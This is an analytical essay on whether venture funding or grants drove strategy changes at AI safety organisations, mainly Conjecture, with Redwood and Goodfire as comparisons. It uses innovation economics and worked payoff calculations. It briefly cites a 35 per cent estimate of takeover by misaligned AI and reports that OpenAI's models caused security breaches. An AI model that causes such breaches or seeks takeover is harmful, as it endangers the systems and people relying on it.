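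It is unconfirmed whether Open Philanthropy ever funded a campaign whose main demand was a halt to AI development. It funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, but that statement did not include a demand to stop. Speaking for himself in October 2023, while he was directing Open Philanthropy's work on AI strategy, Karnofsky said he would choose a worldwide pause if the decision were his alone. But he doubted whether a partial pause would help, and he preferred that companies commit in advance to stop if their models became too dangerous to handle safely.

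Critics think that preferences like these influence what grantees say. Alfour has accused AI safety groups of avoiding the subject of extinction. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation lost Good Ventures' support in 2024, has argued that grantees have reason to avoid anything that might embarrass the donors. That June, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller areas of work. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said his staff would help find other donors for them. Moskovitz said that each area took his attention and energy as well as money, and that he wanted to defend fewer of them. He declined to list every decision because he thought the details would invite more attacks.

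Berger and Moskovitz's account makes the criticism more plausible in one respect. If the donors withdraw from areas that are tiring to defend without saying exactly which ones, a cautious grantee will avoid anything controversial. Even Shlegeris, a favoured grantee, said that friends at Open Philanthropy thought he should be more confident of its money than he was. He was afraid to spend $1 million on a dataset that he might have got for half the price, even if the funder would have considered it worth $10 million. He was worried about wasting money, though, rather than about expressing the wrong opinion.

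Redwood's leaders speak openly about the danger. In the same conversation, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 35 per cent and the chance of some kind of catastrophe at 50 per cent. He also criticised Anthropic at length, although Moskovitz was one of its early investors. Clearly, Open Philanthropy's grantees can say that AI may be catastrophic. But a list of grants cannot show whether they could campaign to ban it and keep their funding, because groups that expect a refusal may never apply.

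## Whether venture money explains the changes of course

The terms of funding can affect how willing people are to try something that may fail, even if nobody tells them what to work on. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled this with a funder who pays a worker for two periods. In each period the worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance of success nobody knows, or avoid working. The new method looks worse at first, but one success gives the worker good reason to think it better than the familiar one.

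Suppose a worker has two periods and can use a familiar method or a new one in each. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 35 per cent chance of always working and otherwise never works. A worker who sticks with the familiar method can expect one success. A worker who starts with the new method, and goes back to the old one if it fails, can expect 0.35 + 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025 successes, which is slightly better. But if the funder stops paying after an early failure, the familiar method yields 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 successes and the new one only 0.70. Trying the new method is no longer worthwhile, because a worker who fails with it can't go back to the familiar one.

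Manso also worked out how a funder who sees only the results should pay someone to try the new method. The cheapest contract covers two periods, and the funder must commit to both in advance. It pays nothing for success in the first period, which would more often come from the familiar method. It rewards success in the second period, including success after an early failure, and in some cases it also pays for the early failure. A series of one-period contracts costs more, and if the new method takes enough work, such contracts cannot persuade anyone to try it.

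Manso's result on cutting people off after a failure is less clear-cut, and he gives ending a start-up's funding as an example. The threat of being cut off discourages slacking but also pushes people towards the familiar method, and either effect can be larger.

By these standards, Conjecture's founders had fairly good terms. Their shares would pay only for late success, and their voting control prevented investors from dismissing them, a protection that Manso thinks can help innovation. They had no promise of more money after an early failure, but most grantees don't either, and grantees have no shares. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect less exploration from venture funding than from grants. Manso also cites Tian and Wang's finding that companies were significantly more innovative when their venture investors tolerated failure.

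### Evidence from laboratories and a lemonade stand

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso, compares two ways of funding biomedical research. It follows 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that commits to scientists for five years at a time, lets them change projects and is lenient at the first review. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards. They generally depended on the federal National Institutes of Health, whose grants usually last three to five years, support a specified project and are hard to renew after a failure.

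The economists gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes scientists before the Hughes appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that an appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The Hughes scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work, which is consistent with taking more risks.

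Hughes scientists may have been more promising than the weighting could capture, and the institute's terms differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show how much the longer commitment mattered by itself. For Conjecture, it suggests that the length of funding and the funder's tolerance of failure matter, but because it compared two kinds of grant, it does not show that selling shares makes researchers more cautious.

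*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that separated the effect of payment terms from the effect of who was selected. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Some received a share of the profits from only the last ten rounds, so early failures did not reduce their pay. They explored more and were more likely to find a new business strategy than volunteers who received a fixed wage or a share of the profits throughout. The threat of dismissal after poor early results reduced exploration. Running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from alignment research, but the experiment supports the idea that people experiment less when an early failure can end their funding.

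### What an investor needs from a company

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 20 per cent of a safety company that has a 5 per cent chance of success and will otherwise be worth nothing. If V is the price of the company when it succeeds, the investor breaks even on average when

0.05 × 0.20 × V = $10 million

V is therefore $1 billion. This calculation leaves out the years the investor has to wait and how much its stake is diluted when the company sells more shares. If dilution halves the stake, the company has to be worth $2 billion.

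A grantmaker who spends $10 million at the same odds needs success to be worth $200 million to the world, but nobody has to be willing to pay that amount. Some investors fall in between. For example, one who would gladly have donated half the money would be content with a company worth $500 million.

Venture investors can tolerate a high chance of failure if success would be enormous and would belong to the shareholders. A company with an even chance of being worth $40 million would return only $4 million on average for the same 20 per cent stake, so it is a worse investment than the long shot. Interpretability research in 2022 did not obviously offer shareholders such a return. A breakthrough might have helped every AI developer, but Conjecture would have had no clear way to charge for it.

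If Conjecture changed course because it needed investment, it would likely have moved, in the months before it had to raise money, towards work it could sell on a large scale. It would also likely have left political campaigning to a separate organisation, because a ban on superintelligence would do little for its share price.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Belief that powerful AI was close | Leaders giving up slow research early, whoever funded it, and perhaps turning to politics |
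| Disappointment with interpretability | Groups leaving the subject after poor results, on grants as well as investment |
| Founders' freedom from investors | Turns that follow the founders' opinions, even at the investors' expense |
| Loss of effective altruist money after FTX | A turn towards customers after November 2022 |
| Public attention after ChatGPT | More campaigning, and stronger commercial rivals, from 2023 |

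### From interpretability to cognitive emulation, 2022 to 2023

The dates rule out FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release as the origin of the first change of course. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Leahy dates the first ideas for cognitive emulation to late summer that year. He gave that date in retrospect, but Conjecture published its harsh assessment of its own research on 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's release.

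The bankruptcy may still have reinforced the decision. Conjecture published that verdict 12 days later and gave limited funds as a reason to concentrate on one agenda. It had also been asking effective altruist funders for a large sum that year, mostly without success. A shortage of philanthropic money could explain why the company stopped pursuing several lines of research at once, but not why it chose to keep cognitive emulation.

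Commercial pressure was probably weak in November 2022. Conjecture still had £7.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, so unless it raised a large amount that year, it began the year with more. According to an unsourced listing, it raised $10 million in October 2022. If so, the company changed course just after raising money, when investors had the least influence over it.

The direction of the change fits commercial pressure somewhat better. Cognitive emulation promised reliable systems that follow instructions, and a business is more likely to pay for those than for an account of what a neuron does. But in 2023 Conjecture presented the idea mainly as a way to make AI safe. A year later, when Leahy was looking for business partners, he said it was unsurprising that the solution was also "the commercial direction people were looking for". He may have seen the sales potential from the beginning,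 but in public he has described it as a welcome consequence.

Redwood's experience is the best evidence that disappointment with interpretability was enough to cause such a turn. Its leaders gave up the subject in about December 2022, with most of an 18-month grant unspent. Redwood's decision and Conjecture's were not fully independent, because the field was small and its members visited one another and read the same unpublished work. But the two groups were not following a general loss of confidence, since both left before most researchers became hopeful about interpretability. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, places the field's first big breakthrough in 2023 and its period of confusion in 2024 and 2025.

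Venture funding may explain more about what Conjecture did next, which was to adopt a new main agenda within about three months, far sooner than Redwood did. A company that will need new investors cannot easily tell them that it has no plan. Belief in short timelines could have caused the same hurry, but Redwood's leaders also thought catastrophic AI quite likely, and they took longer. The founders' control over the company is consistent with either explanation, because it let them choose cognitive emulation without asking their investors but does not show why they preferred it.

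### The new product in 2025

Conjecture changed its product during 2025, when it was running short of cash and commercial pressure would likely have been greatest. The second-hand account of Leahy's retrospective also gives funding and competition as reasons. Unlike the first change of course, this one has no close parallel at a grant-funded group that still had plenty of money.

The other explanations fit this change poorly. Conjecture had given up interpretability more than two years earlier, so disappointment with it cannot have been the cause. FTX had also collapsed too long before to explain the timing, although its collapse left fewer donors who might have rescued the company. The founders had enough votes to refuse investors' orders, but they still needed money for salaries.

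Belief in short timelines makes the change harder to explain without commercial pressure. In 2022 Leahy thought AI might well match people in every area by 2027. If he still believed that in 2025, he would have had little reason to spend scarce time on a new product unless it was meant to make AI safer very soon or the company needed the money.

ChatGPT probably contributed indirectly. Its success drew money and customers to general-purpose models, which became Conjecture's main competition. On this account, public attention added to the commercial pressure, because it made rivals richer and a company without large reserves had to respond.

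Venture funding is least convincing as an explanation of what Conjecture changed to, because the product is unconfirmed. A mass-market application would fit the investor's calculation well, but a specialised safety tool would not. If cognitive emulation had failed to work, poor technical results would have caused the change and the cash shortage would have determined when it happened. Grant-funded groups can face the same deadline, as Apollo did in 2024.

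### Closure and advocacy in 2026

The decision to end the company and the decision to take up advocacy next may have had different causes. Venture funding helps explain why the company ended. If Conjecture could not find enough customers, it could not show new investors a believable way to make a very large return. A grant-funded group in similar trouble could have shrunk to two or three people, as Redwood nearly did, and asked its funder for less money.

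Venture funding explains Leahy's choice to campaign much less well. MIRI had large reserves and no shareholders when it turned to advocacy in 2024, because its leaders thought research would not succeed in time. So belief in short timelines can lead a safety organisation into politics without pressure from investors. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy's retrospective also argued that technical progress was not enough.

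Public attention explains when the campaigning began. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Leahy signed the open letter calling for a pause. Conjecture still had plenty of money and had just announced a new agenda, so a failing company was not his reason for taking up politics. ChatGPT had given him a larger audience, and by 2026 ControlAI could point to results in Parliament, which made full-time advocacy a more attractive alternative to running a struggling company.

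A venture-funded company would be expected to keep advocacy in a separate organization, and ControlAI's separation from Conjecture is consistent with that. MIRI, which had no investors, ran its campaign under its own name. But Conjecture's leaders had other good reasons to keep the campaign separate, including its credibility with politicians.

The founders' freedom is easier to see in this change of course than in the earlier ones. Investors facing a loss would often rather sell the company, try another product or get back any remaining cash than see the chief executive leave for a nonprofit, but Leahy could leave without their permission. It is unclear how much that freedom cost the investors, because they had probably already lost most of their money.

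### An interpretability company that investors wanted

Goodfire is the strongest counterexample to the idea that venture investors push companies out of interpretability. It is a public benefit corporation, like Apollo, and has sold interpretability from the beginning. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024. Less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to its post *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

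Goodfire then raised $150 million in February 2026, in a round led by the venture firm B Capital. The round valued the company at $1.25 billion, more than the $1 billion in the investor's calculation above. If that valuation includes the new money, Goodfire sold a stake of about 12 per cent.

Goodfire found at least two ways to charge for understanding a network, which it describes in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. First, it helps developers find unwanted behaviour in a model, correct it through training and monitor the model in use. It says this approach halved a language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements. Second, it examines scientific models for knowledge people don't yet have. It extracted a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease from a model trained on biological data. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American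 hospital group.

Later in 2026, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire at an even higher price. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The outcome of the talks is unconfirmed. At a price of $5 billion, the shares sold in February for $150 million would be worth about $600 million before any dilution.

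Goodfire's investors also pay for basic research. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that networks are much easier to read than people had thought. One well-known neuron responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which had seemed arbitrary. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023, while at OpenAI, he managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

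If he is right, superposition was not the main reason that neurons in those early models seemed to have several unrelated meanings, and Conjecture's researchers started from a mistaken view in 2022. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that knowing part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron might do something different in combination with others. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considered the work important but warned that the old and new percentages measure different things.

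The research had no obvious customer of its own, yet it made Goodfire more valuable to at least one potential buyer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. Investors can evidently support basic research when they expect a larger company to want the people who do it.

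In 2022, Conjecture may not have been able to do what Goodfire did later. Goodfire started after sparse autoencoders had made interpretability popular and businesses had begun to use language models widely. One of its founders had started DeepMind's interpretability team, and two had worked together at a recruitment software company. Conjecture's Verbalize, by contrast, had little connection to the company's research. Still, Goodfire's example makes it harder to argue that venture funding ruled out interpretability. Conjecture left interpretability just before investors began to value it, which suggests that its leaders were acting on their own judgement of the research.

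### A small start-up between two kinds of funder

Another start-up had trouble raising money from both investors and grantmakers. Its founder wanted to build software to automate safety research. When a researcher asked it to repeat a published experiment with some change, it would write the code, run the experiment and report the results. After several unsuccessful grant applications, the founder and a partner raised $125,000 in 2025 in return for a right to future shares. They spent more than half of it on computing and contractors, and the rest would have covered two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months.

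They joined an accelerator, a training programme for start-ups, and learned that most safety companies able to attract investors sold security software. Raising a large sum would have meant giving up much of their original aim. After the partnership ended, the founder stopped pursuing a commercial route and eventually asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million. It refused in April 2026, saying that the founder had too little research experience. By then AI companies had built several similar features into their own coding tools.

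The founder also blames personal mistakes, including attempting too much and showing the software to other people too late. A better-run project might have persuaded either kind of funder, but the investors wanted a product with a market, while the grantmaker wanted researchers with a track record. A group that satisfies neither may close without ever changing its research to suit a funder, so it will not appear in a comparison of organisations that changed course.

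### What a handful of cases cannot establish

Conjecture, Redwood, Apollo and MIRI all changed direction, so a simple count can't show whether investors make such changes more likely. A useful comparison would need far more organisations. If half of all grant-funded safety groups gave up their first agenda within three years, and 80 per cent of venture-funded ones did, a researcher would need about 40 organisations of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Probably fewer than 40 venture-funded safety companies have existed for three years.

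Even a larger sample would not settle the question, because founders choose their funders. Leahy wanted a large sum quickly partly because he thought powerful AI was close, and the same belief would make him impatient with slow research. Venture-funded companies could therefore change course more often even if investors had no effect on them. The Hughes study reduced this problem by comparing scientists who had similar records before their appointment. Nobody can do that convincingly for a few young organisations whose founders had little or no record of running a laboratory.

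Conjecture's internal records would be more useful than a few more cases. Letters to investors from the autumn of 2022 would show whether the founders were already presenting cognitive emulation as something to sell. Budgets and test results from early 2025 would show whether they changed the product because money was running out, the method did not work, or they had found something they thought was better.
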